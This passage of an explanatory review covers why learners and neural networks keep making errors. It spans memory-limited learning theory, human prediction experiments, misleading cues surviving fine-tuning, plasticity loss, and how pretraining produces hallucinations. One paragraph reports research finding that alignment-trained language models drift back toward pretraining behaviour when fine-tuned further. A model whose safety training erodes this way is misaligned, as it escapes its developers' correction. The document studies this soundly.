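does not die out as time goes on. This is the information that the next observation carries about everything after it, beyond what the agent already has in memory. For an agent that remembers everything, the quantity may shrink to zero while it stays positive for a smaller agent in the same world.

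Their illustration is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which a fixed table sets each cell's next color from its own color and those of its two neighbors. The table never changes, but the rule can run any computer program. In their simulation, a neural network saw 16 of 32 cells and had to predict them up to 16 steps ahead, while the hidden cells kept influencing the visible ones. Deeper networks predicted better, and doubling the network's size roughly halved its error on predictions further ahead.

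Kumar and colleagues capped the information their agents could hold in memory. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such caps are hard to measure and enforce outside simple cases, and that they rule out the usual remedy of building a bigger agent. Their 2025 formulation instead makes the agent part of its environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that all follow the same fixed rule. The grid can run any program, and an agent is a program running on a finite patch of it. However large the patch, the rest of the grid is larger, so the agent is always limited, even without an imposed cap.

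They also propose a goal for such an agent, *interactivity*, which is high when the agent's future behavior is complex but still predictable from its past. They prove that the agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent which stops learning does worse than it could. In their experiments, ordinary nonlinear deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

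The result about stopping depends heavily on the goal, which is interactivity. In practice, interactivity is measured by how much continued learning reduces prediction error compared with an agent that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops scores zero by definition. An agent pursuing this goal also changes its own behavior, which creates some of the change it has to learn. The argument that every agent is smaller than its world is more general, but it does not show that a given task, such as quoting refund periods, is too big for a given model.

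### Forgetting and implasticity

A learner with a full memory can make errors by losing something it knew or by failing to take in something new. Kumar and colleagues call these *forgetting* and *implasticity*, and in the 2023 paper they prove that the two together make up all the error that limited memory causes.

Write $H_t$ for everything observed up to time $t$ and $Y_{t+1}$ for the outcome to predict. The error due to limited memory is

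$$I(Y_{t+1};\, H_t \mid U_t)$$

This is the information about the next outcome that the full record contains and the learner's memory lacks. Kumar and colleagues trace it back to the updates that caused it. For the update $k$ steps ago, in which the learner saw observation $O_{t-k}$ and its memory went from $U_{t-k-1}$ to $U_{t-k}$, the two parts are

$$\text{forgetting: } I(Y_{t+1};\, U_{t-k-1} \mid U_{t-k}, H_{t-k:t})$$

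$$\text{implasticity: } I(Y_{t+1};\, O_{t-k} \mid U_{t-k}, H_{t-k+1:t})$$

where $H_{a:b}$ stands for the observations from time $a$ to time $b$. Forgetting is useful information that was in the old memory and is in neither the new memory nor the data since. Implasticity is useful information that was in the observation and is in neither the new memory nor any later data. Adding both parts over every past update gives the total error.

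Suppose a shop assistant can remember only one yes-or-no fact. On Monday it is told whether clothes are refundable, and on Tuesday whether electronics are. For each, yes and no were equally likely beforehand. On Wednesday a customer asks about one of the two, chosen by a coin flip. If the assistant kept Monday's fact and ignored Tuesday's, it lacks one bit of information when the question is about electronics and none when it is about clothes, so its average error is half a bit. The average is the same if it replaced Monday's fact with Tuesday's, but the error is then entirely due to forgetting, whereas in the first case it is entirely due to implasticity.

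Both assistants answer 25 percent of questions wrongly, since each has to guess half the time. To tell them apart, one has to look at which products they get wrong. How much an assistant loses by forgetting also depends on what customers ask later. If they only ever ask about electronics, replacing the old fact loses nothing useful, while keeping it loses a full bit of information. For this reason Kumar and colleagues do not regard all forgetting as harmful, and they criticize the common practice of scoring learners on old tasks that may never return.

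The 2023 formulas start from one error and look back at the updates behind it. The 2024 revision starts from one update and adds up everything it will cost:

$$\text{forgetting: } I(X_{t+2:T};\, U_t \mid U_{t+1}, X_{t+1})$$

$$\text{implasticity: } I(X_{t+1:T};\, X_t \mid U_t)$$

Here $T$ is the end of the run, and averaging these quantities over all updates gives the learner's long-run average error. The 2023 paper had a similar forward-looking version, but it held only if the inputs were independent of the past and if the memory and data had a stable statistical pattern. The revision drops both conditions.

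The 2023 and 2024 formulas give different results if customers keep coming and each reveals the right answer after asking. For the assistant that overwrote the clothing fact, Tuesday's update adds half a bit of error on Wednesday. It adds only a quarter of a bit on Thursday, because by Thursday there is an even chance that the data have already supplied the fact again. The 2023 formulas list each day's error separately, while the 2024 formula attributes the total to Tuesday's update. That total approaches one bit, the size of the erased fact.

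Neither version treats implasticity as a malfunction, because an assistant with a full memory has to ignore something, and ignoring Tuesday's news may be the right choice. The next section covers a different cause of implasticity, a trained network's declining ability to learn. Both versions assume that the learner makes perfect use of what it remembers. A model that holds the right fact and still gives a wrong answer has a further error, which the 2023 paper calls inferential and which extra memory would not remove.

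### When more memory stops helping

A natural way to test for a capability limit is to try a bigger model. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) uses an economic model to show when that should work. A learner must find out which of $N$ possible states the world is in. The state never changes. In each period the learner guesses, then receives a noisy signal, and never finds out whether the guess was right. Its memory can take only $M$ different values. The current value determines the guess, and each signal may change that value. With unlimited memory, the learner would eventually be certain of the truth.

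A learner with two memory values and two possible states to choose between does best by guessing whichever state the latest signal indicated. If signals are right three times in four, the learner will be wrong 25 percent of the time, however many signals it receives. It acts as though the world could change completely every day, but only because it has no memory to record that yesterday's signal agreed with today's.

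Adding a third memory value can bring the error rate arbitrarily close to 10 percent. The new value is a middle position between two confident ones. The learner rarely leaves a confident position, because it does so only when a contrary signal arrives and a random draw also permits the move. This small addition to memory makes its guesses look steady, as if it now believed the world changes more slowly.

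With three possible states and three memory values, a different kind of error can appear, in which a learner does better overall by never giving a certain answer, however much evidence for it arrives. Suppose each signal points to the true state half the time and to each of the others a quarter of the time. A learner that follows the latest signal is right 50 percent of the time. A learner that ignores one state, and uses all its memory to tell the other two apart, is right up to 80 percent of the time when one of those two is true and never when the third is. If all three are equally likely, that averages about 53 percent. An observer could easily mistake the learner's failure to give the third answer for a prejudice or for an objective that penalizes that answer.

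Leung proves that for any number of states above two, neglecting a state is optimal in some problems, even when a memory value is available for every state. The states most likely to be neglected are improbable, unimportant or hard to distinguish from another state. In any fixed problem, though, no state is neglected once memory is large enough. More memory always lowers the smallest achievable error, which falls toward zero at least exponentially in the ratio $M/N$.

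The result changes if the problem grows with the memory, so that $N$ grows roughly as $M^h$. When $h$ is below 1, memory grows faster than the problem and the error still goes to zero. When $h$ is 1 or more, the learner eventually neglects almost all states. If no small group of states holds a substantial share of the probability, its error rate then approaches 100 percent, even though its memory grows without limit. The proof assumes that no single signal is ever decisive and that most states remain distinguishable.

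Kumar and colleagues consider an agent whose memory grows while it faces a single, endlessly complex world. They want test environments in which the smallest achievable error falls in proportion to $1/c^k$, where $c$ is the agent's capacity and $k$ is a positive constant. If $k = 1$, multiplying the capacity by ten always cuts that error to a tenth. Many current benchmarks are small enough that a large agent has almost no error left to remove.

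Trying a bigger model for the refund assistant is therefore informative only if the job stays the same size. If the shop doubles both the model's size and the number of product categories, an unchanged error rate would not rule out a capability limit. A failure to improve may also reflect how the model uses its memory. Leung considers a learner that stores recent signals exactly and reasons perfectly about them. With two possible signals, a memory with 1,024 possible values can hold only the last ten signals. A learner that instead stores a running summary of how strongly the evidence favors each state improves much faster as memory grows.

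### Leaky memory or belief in change

The number of memory values is known in Leung's model, but with people and neural networks, an observer usually has to infer the memory limit from behavior. Some limits produce exactly the same behavior as a belief that the world is changing.

One example is the shop that wrongly believes a constant price drifts and so keeps its gain at 0.5. Another shop might have no such belief but a leaky memory, in which the weight of each old sale halves with every new sale. It would quote the same prices to the cent, so no analysis of the quotes could tell the two explanations apart.

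A noisy memory is easier to tell apart. Suppose the stored quote picks up a random error with variance 1 every night. This error affects the shop's mistakes in the same way as a real overnight drift in the price, so the best gain is again 0.5, but now a quick correction helps because it removes the stored errors.

| Price | Learner (gain 0.5) | Mean squared prediction error | Correlation of successive errors |
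|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Believes the price drifts | 2.67 | −0.25 |
| Constant | Leaky memory | 2.67 | −0.25 |
| Constant | Noisy memory | 4.00 | 0 |
| Drifting | Correct belief, sound memory | 4.00 | 0 |

The noisy shop's errors match those of a sound learner in a drifting market, but sales in the shop's constant market scatter around one fixed price instead of wandering as they do in the drifting one.

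A limited memory does not always favor a high gain. Kumar and colleagues studied a similar tracker and found that when storage noise does not depend on the gain, the best gain rises with the noise. When they instead capped the total information in memory, a higher gain increased the storage noise, and the best gain was the same at every capacity.

People also follow recent outcomes when nothing is changing. The usual explanation is that they live in a changing world and assume the experiment is changing too. In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2024) propose instead that people are limited by the mental effort their beliefs require. In their experiment, participants predicted which of two rods lightning would strike next. Each strike was independent of the others, and the probability stayed fixed within a "town".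 Each participant went through ten towns, watching 200 strikes in each and then predicting the next 200, without being told how the strikes were generated. Across participants, the probability of a given outcome ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Twenty people took part, and the analysis covers the 19 who finished.

The best strategy is to pick the more likely rod every time. Participants only partly followed this strategy, choosing a rod with a 55 percent chance on about 60 percent of trials. At all 19 probabilities, they were also more likely to predict an outcome if it had just occurred. This *attractive* effect alone is consistent with almost any account of limited or mistaken learning.

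The study compared two kinds of mental cost. In both, the learner holds the belief that best balances closeness to the exact Bayesian answer against the cost of holding it. If *precision* is costly, the cost rises as the range of likely probabilities narrows, so the learner does best to flatten its belief a little after every trial. This repeated flattening shrinks the weight of old evidence by a constant factor per trial, which produces a leaky memory. If *unpredictability* is costly, the learner prefers to believe in worlds whose outcomes are easy to predict. Its belief settles, but on a world more predictable than the real one. If it allows for the possibility that each strike depends on earlier ones, it settles on a dependence that isn't there, and so it can still follow recent outcomes.

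Prat-Carrabin and colleagues fitted eight models, combining each cost with learners that used zero to three previous strikes. Overall fit did not decide between the costs, because a model with costly unpredictability fitted 60 percent of participants best and one with costly precision fitted the other 40 percent.

The effect of the outcome three trials back was more informative. With the two outcomes labelled A and B, participants predicted A less often after the sequence ABA than after BBA, although ABA contains more As. This *repulsive* effect was statistically significant at eight of the 19 probabilities, all between 0.25 and 0.75. Of the eight models, only those that combined a penalty for precision with attention to previous strikes produced it.

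This happens because such a learner keeps leaky counts of pairs. After ABA, the latest outcome is an A and the learner has just seen an A followed by a B, so it leans toward B. After BBA, it has no recent evidence about what follows an A. If the AB pair still counts as half an observation and the learner started with no preference, its estimate that another A comes next is $1/2.5$, or 40 percent, after ABA and 50 percent after BBA. The repulsive effect also appeared among the participants whose overall behavior the unpredictability models fitted best, although those models cannot produce it. A model can therefore fit overall behavior best and still be wrong about the mechanism.

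This is good evidence for costly precision over costly unpredictability, but not against a belief in change, because the study fitted no model of that belief. A learner who thought that the pair probabilities kept changing would also discount old pairs and should show the same reversal after ABA. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues acknowledge that leaky counting closely approximates such models and can have different origins. They argue against a belief in change on the grounds that it doesn't explain why people fail to notice that nothing changes. There was little sign that participants learned this as they went, since in most comparisons their predictions did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of a town. But 400 lightning flashes might well be too few to overturn an assumption built up over a lifetime.

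Separating the two explanations would require a test for which they predict different results. A running tally of strikes on the screen should help people who forget old strikes, but do little for people who think old strikes no longer count. A credible statement that the odds in each town are fixed should help the second group more than the first. Better predictions under higher payoffs would not show that memory had improved, because higher payoffs should make precise beliefs worth the effort but also make people pick the likelier option more consistently.

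## Why fine-tuning can fail to change what a network has learned

A network with enough capacity can still fail to learn a correction. Fine-tuning starts from the weights left by earlier training, which may favor an old solution or respond poorly to any new data. A developer who sees only the wrong answers could easily mistake either problem for a lack of capacity, but the remedies differ. A network that lacks knowledge or capacity needs the missing facts, a better way of using its existing capacity, or more weights. A network that keeps returning to an old solution needs training in which that solution fails. If the weights have lost the ability to learn, the developer has to replace some of them or make them easier to change.

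### Too little knowledge or capacity

Some networks seem to be too small for a task. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) tracked when Pythia models learned to pick up a labeling rule from a few examples in the prompt. Pythia is a family of public language models with copies saved at many points in training. The model with 70 million weights never acquired this skill in 143,000 training steps. A model with 160 million weights acquired it after about 12,400 steps, and models with 410 million and 1 billion weights acquired it before step 4,000.

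A score that stops rising is weaker evidence of a capacity limit. *Pioneer Agent*, a company paper by Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), describes a system in which one language model plans the fine-tuning of a smaller one. On the harder part of the ARC reasoning benchmark, a Llama model with 3 billion weights rose from 5.3 to 61.3 percent after it learned the answer format. Training on written-out reasoning raised the score to 68.6 percent, and adding more data and reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 72.6. A developer who stopped at 61.3 percent might have taken it for the limit of a model that size, although better training could add at least 11 points. Five further attempts all scored below 72.6 percent. That plateau could be a capacity limit, or the system may have failed to find a better way to train the model.

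### How a misleading cue survives clean data

A network can have the capacity and knowledge for the right solution and still keep using a wrong one. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They added a box of three by three pixels to some of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The position of the box depended on the class, with one position for planes and another for cats, for example. Networks learn such a cue more easily than the shapes of objects, and these networks came to rely on it.

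The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 clean images, without boxes, and tested them in several ways. On some test images, they put the box in a random place. On others, they kept the box but swapped the object, for example replacing a plane with a cat, and counted how often the network still gave the class the box indicated. The table shows results for networks whose original training data had boxes in 60 percent of images.

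| Fine-tuning method | Correct, no box (%) | Correct, box in random place (%) | Follows box after object swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Proposed remedy | 74.1 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks recognized about three-quarters of the clean images, so they could recognize objects. But when an image contained a box, they mostly relied on the box rather than the object. A developer who tested them only on clean images would have missed this problem.

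The clean images could not correct the network's reliance on the box, because none of them showed a box that conflicted with the object. Any response to a box fits such data equally well, so the outcome depends on the starting weights, and small steps from those weights leave the old response in place. One exception supports this reading. When the box had predicted the class perfectly in the original training, the network had learned nothing about objects, so it had to change its whole method to fit the clean images, and it did so even at a small learning rate. Reliance on the box survived when the network already had a second method that worked on the clean images.

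Lubana and colleagues describe the result geometrically. Treat all the weights of a network as one point $\theta$. Between an original network $\theta_1$ and a fine-tuned one $\theta_2$ runs a straight line of intermediate networks:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Two networks are linearly connected if, at every point on the line between them, the *loss* (the error that training reduces) is no higher than a straight-line blend of its values at the two ends. Otherwise, a barrier separates them. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains after the networks' units are reordered to match, the networks must rely on different features of the input. They prove this for a simple network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones.

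Networks fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates stayed linearly connected to the originals on images with boxes, and responded to the tests in much the same way. A large learning rate produced a barrier, and the resulting network ignored the box. But large learning rates also tend to distort useful features, so that fine-tuning needs about as much data as training from scratch. The converse of the conjecture does not hold, because two networks that rely on different features can sometimes be linearly connected. The absence of a barrier therefore does not prove that a network still uses the old cue.

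The proposed remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately builds such a barrier. It minimizes a sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{barrier}} + \tfrac{1}{K}\,L_{\text{invariance}}$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary loss on the clean images. For $L_{\text{barrier}}$, the algorithm picks a random point on the line between the current weights and the original ones, measures the loss there on images *with* boxes, and penalizes any difference from 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37 percent for the right class, so this term pushes the network away from the region where the old solution works. Many solutions lie outside that region, and $L_{\text{invariance}}$ selects among them by reducing, for each of the $K$ classes, the distance between the network's average internal responses to images with and without boxes.

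On CIFAR-10, the remedy almost completely removed the network's reliance on the box, as the last row of the table shows. Two existing methods, one that retrains only the final layer and one that retrains it before the rest, did not achieve this. The remedy worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When 90 percent of the original images had boxes, the repaired network still followed the box in 46 percent of object swaps. The remedy also requires the developer to know which cue is misleading and to have images with and without it. If the developer can edit the cue freely, it would probably be simpler to add images in which the box and object disagree.

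### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

A model can also get its fine-tuning examples right by adjusting an old ability, then fail on inputs where that adjustment doesn't work. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to count letters in strings. In one version, the letter to count was *a* in 99.9 percent of cases and *b* in the rest. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings that often or always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get strings with this pattern right by counting *a* and adding one. It did well on new strings that had the pattern but badly on strings that didn't.

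To test whether the old ability remained, the researchers removed the neurons whose absence most improved counting of *a*. In models fine-tuned at a hundredth of the original learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability, while the new one declined. Jain and colleagues call these neurons a *wrapper* around the old ability. A simple classifier could also recover the count of *a* from the fine-tuned model's intermediate activity. The refund assistant's narrow rule about laptops and phones could be a similar wrapper around the old 60-day rule.

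The outcome depended heavily on what the model already knew. If its original training had included enough practice at counting *b*, it learned to count *b* properly, even when most of the fine-tuning strings allowed the shortcut. It learned the shortcut when it almost entirely lacked the right ability but had one that was nearly right. The remedy then is to teach the missing ability or to break the pattern in the data. The learning rate also mattered, because larger steps did change the model's internal computation when the data had no misleading pattern.

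Jain and colleagues then retrained the altered models on their original task. Models whose original training had included enough practice at both letters regained the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models with a wrapper took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had never learned to count *a*. This modest saving of a third is some evidence that the ability was still there, but the pruning result is better evidence.

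They also trained models on short children's stories and then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. A classifier still found twists in 12 to 69 percent of the resulting stories, depending on the fine-tuning method. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the share was 44 to 88 percent, compared with 31 percent for a model whose earlier training had included no twists. An error that seems to be gone after fine-tuning may therefore return after a little more training on something else.

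Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found a similar pattern in larger models. Language models that had undergone alignment training moved back toward their pretraining behavior when fine-tuned further, and this tendency grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. They attribute this to the amount of data behind each behavior, since a small disturbance degrades what a model learned from a small dataset much more than what it learned from a huge one. The experiments measured outputs, so they cannot show whether a handful of neurons is responsible, as in the counting models.

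### Networks that learn less the longer they train

The networks discussed so far could learn, but training put little pressure on them to change the relevant part of their behavior. In *plasticity loss*, a trained network becomes less able to learn new things in general. This differs from the implasticity described in the previous section, which can be reasonable when a learner's memory is full.

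Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity loss in eight language models with between 5 and 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, then began again with fresh English text. The models went through up to 48 of these 40-billion-token cycles. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. They also cleared the training algorithm's record of past updates before each language, so that any decline in learning speed had to come from the weights.

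At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. The average loss during Vietnamese training fell by about 0.5 percent in the model with 53 million weights and by more than 1.5 percent in the largest. But every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, starting right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the one with 83 million weights. The decline was most severe in the smallest model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small, though, and differences in how much each language helps with Vietnamese often hid it.

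They fitted a formula to the point where the decline begins. With $P$ weights, it begins after $T$ blocks of 5 billion tokens, where

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.8269}$$

Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size multiplies the number of training tokens at which the decline begins by only about 1.8. The formula predicts that the decline begins at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights, 10 trillion for 8 billion weights, and 81 trillion for 100 billion. Developers already train some models past the predicted point. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, according to Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*.

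But the prediction for 8 billion weights extends the formula to a model 25 times larger than any in the experiment, and two of the eight models it is based on lie well off the line. The formula also predicts only when learning starts to get worse, not by how much. The effect was small in the largest model tested, so a much larger model could pass that point and learn only slightly worse.

Models with 5, 12 and 27 million weights also declined, though more slowly, when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages instead of rotating through them. Sudden changes in the data therefore cannot be the only cause. The 27-million-weight model fell below its first Vietnamese result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion under rotation. Training on 475 billion tokens is extreme for a model of this size, at about 17,600 tokens per weight, compared with about 1,900 for Llama-3-8B.

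### When more training makes later training worse

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that their formula agrees with results on larger models from Springer and colleagues, who fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B, a public model with about 1 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy trained on more tokens scored up to 3 percent worse than the other on a test of instruction following and about 2 percent worse on reasoning. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens.

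The studies seem to have found different faults, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. Springer and colleagues attribute their result mainly to models' growing sensitivity to changes in their weights. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, those that had trained longer lost more of what they had learned. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. A model that has trained longer can still change, but each change does more damage to its other abilities. Gentler fine-tuning reduces the damage but also limits what the model learns. In the OLMo comparison, the copies also differed in their learning rate when they were saved, which could have affected the result. The experiments with small models removed that difference, and sensitivity still grew.

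Too much fine-tuning on examples can also make later fine-tuning by reward less effective. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on worked mathematics problems, using either 2 or 32 passes through the problems. The 32-pass model had a slightly higher average score at first (10.0 against 9.1), but a lower one after reward training (14.9 against 17.0). Its weights changed less during reward training even though it received larger correction signals.

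Besides weights that are hard to change, a lack of variety in the model's outputs may also help explain why fine-tuning fails. After 32 passes, the model gave nearly all its probability to a single next token, and it gained less from having several attempts at a problem. Reward training then has few new answers to reinforce.

Liu and colleagues repaired the overtrained model by averaging its weights with those of the model from before fine-tuning, then returning the neurons most responsible for its overconfident predictions to their earlier values. This lowered the score to 5.4, but the repaired model reached 17.5 after reward training. Averaging alone gave 17.0, so it accounted for most of the recovery. In a model with 8 billion weights, trained by reward on simulated retail customer service, the final average was 52.5 after excessive training, only 1.3 points below the 53.8 after moderate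 training, and the repair raised it to 53.9.

Pretraining choices can affect how well later corrections work, so some of the difficulty can be avoided before fine-tuning begins. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights using different values of *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Values above the usual 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning. In one model that trained for 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best scores on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues measure plasticity by the final score, which also reflects what the model knew beforehand, so their result does not isolate the ability to learn.

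### Why training does not free trapped units

If a network's weights have reached a poor state, one might expect further training to move them out of it. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove that in some states it cannot. Their argument rests on how gradient descent, the standard training method, updates a weight. For a connection from unit $u$ to unit $v$, the update is proportional to

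$$h_u \, \delta_v$$

where $h_u$ is the output of unit $u$ and $\delta_v$ is the error signal that reaches unit $v$.

A *frozen* unit's output no longer responds to small changes in its input. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If the total input is negative for every example, the unit's error signal $\delta_v$ is always zero, so its incoming weights never change, whatever the right answers are.

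*Duplicated* units can learn, but a pair can learn only what a single unit could. If two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they produce the same output for every example and receive the same error signal, so their updates are identical and they remain duplicates. The theorem also covers looser forms of duplication, in which individual weights differ but certain sums of them match. Both traps hold for any training data, so better examples would not help, unlike in the case of the misleading box. A network trained with Adam, a more elaborate method that adapts the step size for each weight, also remains trapped if Adam's record of past updates starts when the duplication does.

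The researchers tested this by widening a trained network with copies of its own units. Under ordinary training, the wide network could still do only what the narrow one could. Breaking the symmetry between the copies let it move past this limit. In simple networks, a single step with random noise one-hundredth the size of the gradient was enough to start this change. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also worked. Vision transformers, which are image networks built like language models, moved past the limit but stayed close to it.

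Joudaki and colleagues also argue that ordinary training pushes networks toward these traps. Compressing the input into a few shared features helps a network generalize on its current task, but it makes units redundant, leaving fewer free for the next task.

The theorem requires exact freezing or exact duplication, and real language models may only approximate these conditions. Their units usually respond a little to every input, so a nearly inactive unit can still learn slowly. In the multilingual study, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of units in one layer of the 53-million-weight model had become nearly inactive. But the 12-million-weight model kept getting worse without any further rise in inactive units. The average size of the weights and changes in attention did not consistently track the decline either. Trapped units are a proven way for a network to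 lose plasticity, but the evidence does not show that they caused the loss in these models.

### Resetting where a network looks

An experiment by Dong on *attention heads* comes closer to locating a cause. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head's query and key weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and its value and output weights determine what it passes along from them. The target skill was continuing a repeated sequence. When a token reappears, the model should predict whatever followed it the first time, which requires heads in two layers to work together.

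Dong trained a 70-million-weight Pythia network on plain text for varying numbers of steps, then mixed in passages of repeated tokens. With no initial plain-text training, the skill appeared after about 506 steps. It took 1,108 steps after 600 steps of plain text and 1,115 after 1,200. After 3,600 steps of plain text, the skill did not appear in 4,400 further steps. The network's loss on held-out text fell from 5.46 to 1.63 throughout the plain-text training, so the usual measure of progress showed no sign of the problem.

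Doubling the share of repeated passages rescued none of three such networks. Giving them fresh weights in the right place did.

| Weights reset in the aged network | Networks that then learned the skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
| Query and key | 6 of 6 |
| Value and output | 0 of 6 |
| All attention weights | 6 of 6 |

Resetting the value and output weights helped no more than resetting nothing. This fits the pattern seen during the plain-text training, when the delay in learning grew as the heads' attention became more sharply focused. Dong concludes that the heads had become specialized for other functions and that too few were free to form the new pair. The network's size cannot explain the failure, because the same network had learned the skill easily before the extra training.

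A large enough increase in repeated passages could still make the heads change, but a moderate one had no visible effect. When these passages made up between 60 and 69 percent of the mixture, neither network tested learned the skill. At about 71 percent, two of three aged networks did, and at a slightly higher share, both networks tested did. A share that high leaves little room for other data, and a reset erases the old attention patterns of the heads involved, so either remedy could make the model lose other abilities.

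A single independent researcher did this work, and compared query and key weights with value weights in only six aged networks of one small size. A coarser reset of all the attention weights also worked in networks with 160 and 410 million weights. Larger networks could learn for longer, with the cutoff at about 3,200 steps for 70 million weights and beyond 8,000 for 410 million. Dong acknowledges that these runs used far less data per step than normal pretraining, so the step counts do not carry over to commercial models. The split between six successes and none is hard to attribute to chance, but it concerns only one simple skill.

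### True limits and fixable biases

Most of the failures in these experiments went away when researchers changed the training or reset some weights, without adding any capacity. By that standard, they were fixable biases. The best candidate for a true limit is the 70-million-weight model that never learned to pick up a labeling rule, and even there another kind of training might have succeeded. But the experiments favor this conclusion because researchers usually built the fault in themselves, knew where it was, and in several cases set out to show that a particular repair worked. A developer with an unexplained error has none of these advantages.

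Whether a bias can be fixed also depends on what the developer knows and has access to. Liu and colleagues needed the weights from before fine-tuning, Han and colleagues had to change pretraining, and Lubana and colleagues had to know which cue was misleading. A developer who can only upload conversations to fine-tune another company's model can't use the first two methods and may not know which cue is misleading. For that developer, a bias in the model's weights can be as hard to fix as a lack of capacity.

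General plasticity loss seems unlikely to be the main reason a large commercial model keeps quoting the wrong refund period. The measured effects in the larger models are a few percent or a few points, far too little to explain 120 wrong answers out of 200. It is more plausible that the shop's thousand conversations included no cases where the old solution failed, or that the model learned a patch that covers only laptops and phones. Still, Dong's result is a reason not to dismiss plasticity loss altogether. In that case, a network lost the ability to learn one particular skill while its average performance kept improving, so measuring how well it learned in general would have missed the problem.

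## Errors made reasonable by missing facts, changing facts and scoring rules

A network can keep giving wrong answers even when it has ample capacity and its weights still respond to training. Its training text may lack the fact a user asks about, or may state an old answer far more often than the current one. Its developer may also use a scoring rule that doesn't penalize wrong guesses. In these situations, the wrong answer can be the best response to the training the network received, and a better learner would make much the same errors.

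Of these errors, researchers have most fully explained *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods that a language model states confidently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that pretraining leads to such errors even when the training text contains no mistakes, and that the usual scoring then rewards models for guessing.

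### How true text leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues show that a model that predicts text well must make errors wherever it cannot tell true statements from false ones, even if it was trained only on true statements. A model could avoid falsehoods by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting its training text, but it would then predict new text poorly, and pretraining rewards good prediction.

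They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and imagine a test of telling them apart. Half the test items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the source of the training data. The other half are errors, chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test if we count it as judging a text valid whenever it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of generating errors then satisfies

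$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test items it misjudges. The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the probability that the model assigns to all the texts above its threshold and the share of real text that falls among them.

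The factor of two comes from the two ways the model can misclassify an item. An error that the model classifies as valid makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, at least twice as large. If the model instead classifies valid texts as errors, some share of real text lies below its threshold, and a calibrated model must put about the same share of its own probability there. The valid texts below the threshold can receive at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, because each receives at most $1/|E|$, so the rest must fall on errors.

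An example is a person whose birthday never appears in the training text. Ignoring leap years, there are 365 possible statements of the date, of which 364 are errors. A calibrated model with no information gives each date a probability of $1/365$, just below the threshold of $1/364$, so it classifies every date as an error. It is wrong only on the true half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is one half. No date's probability exceeds the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero, and the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate, $364/365$, is also 99.7 percent.

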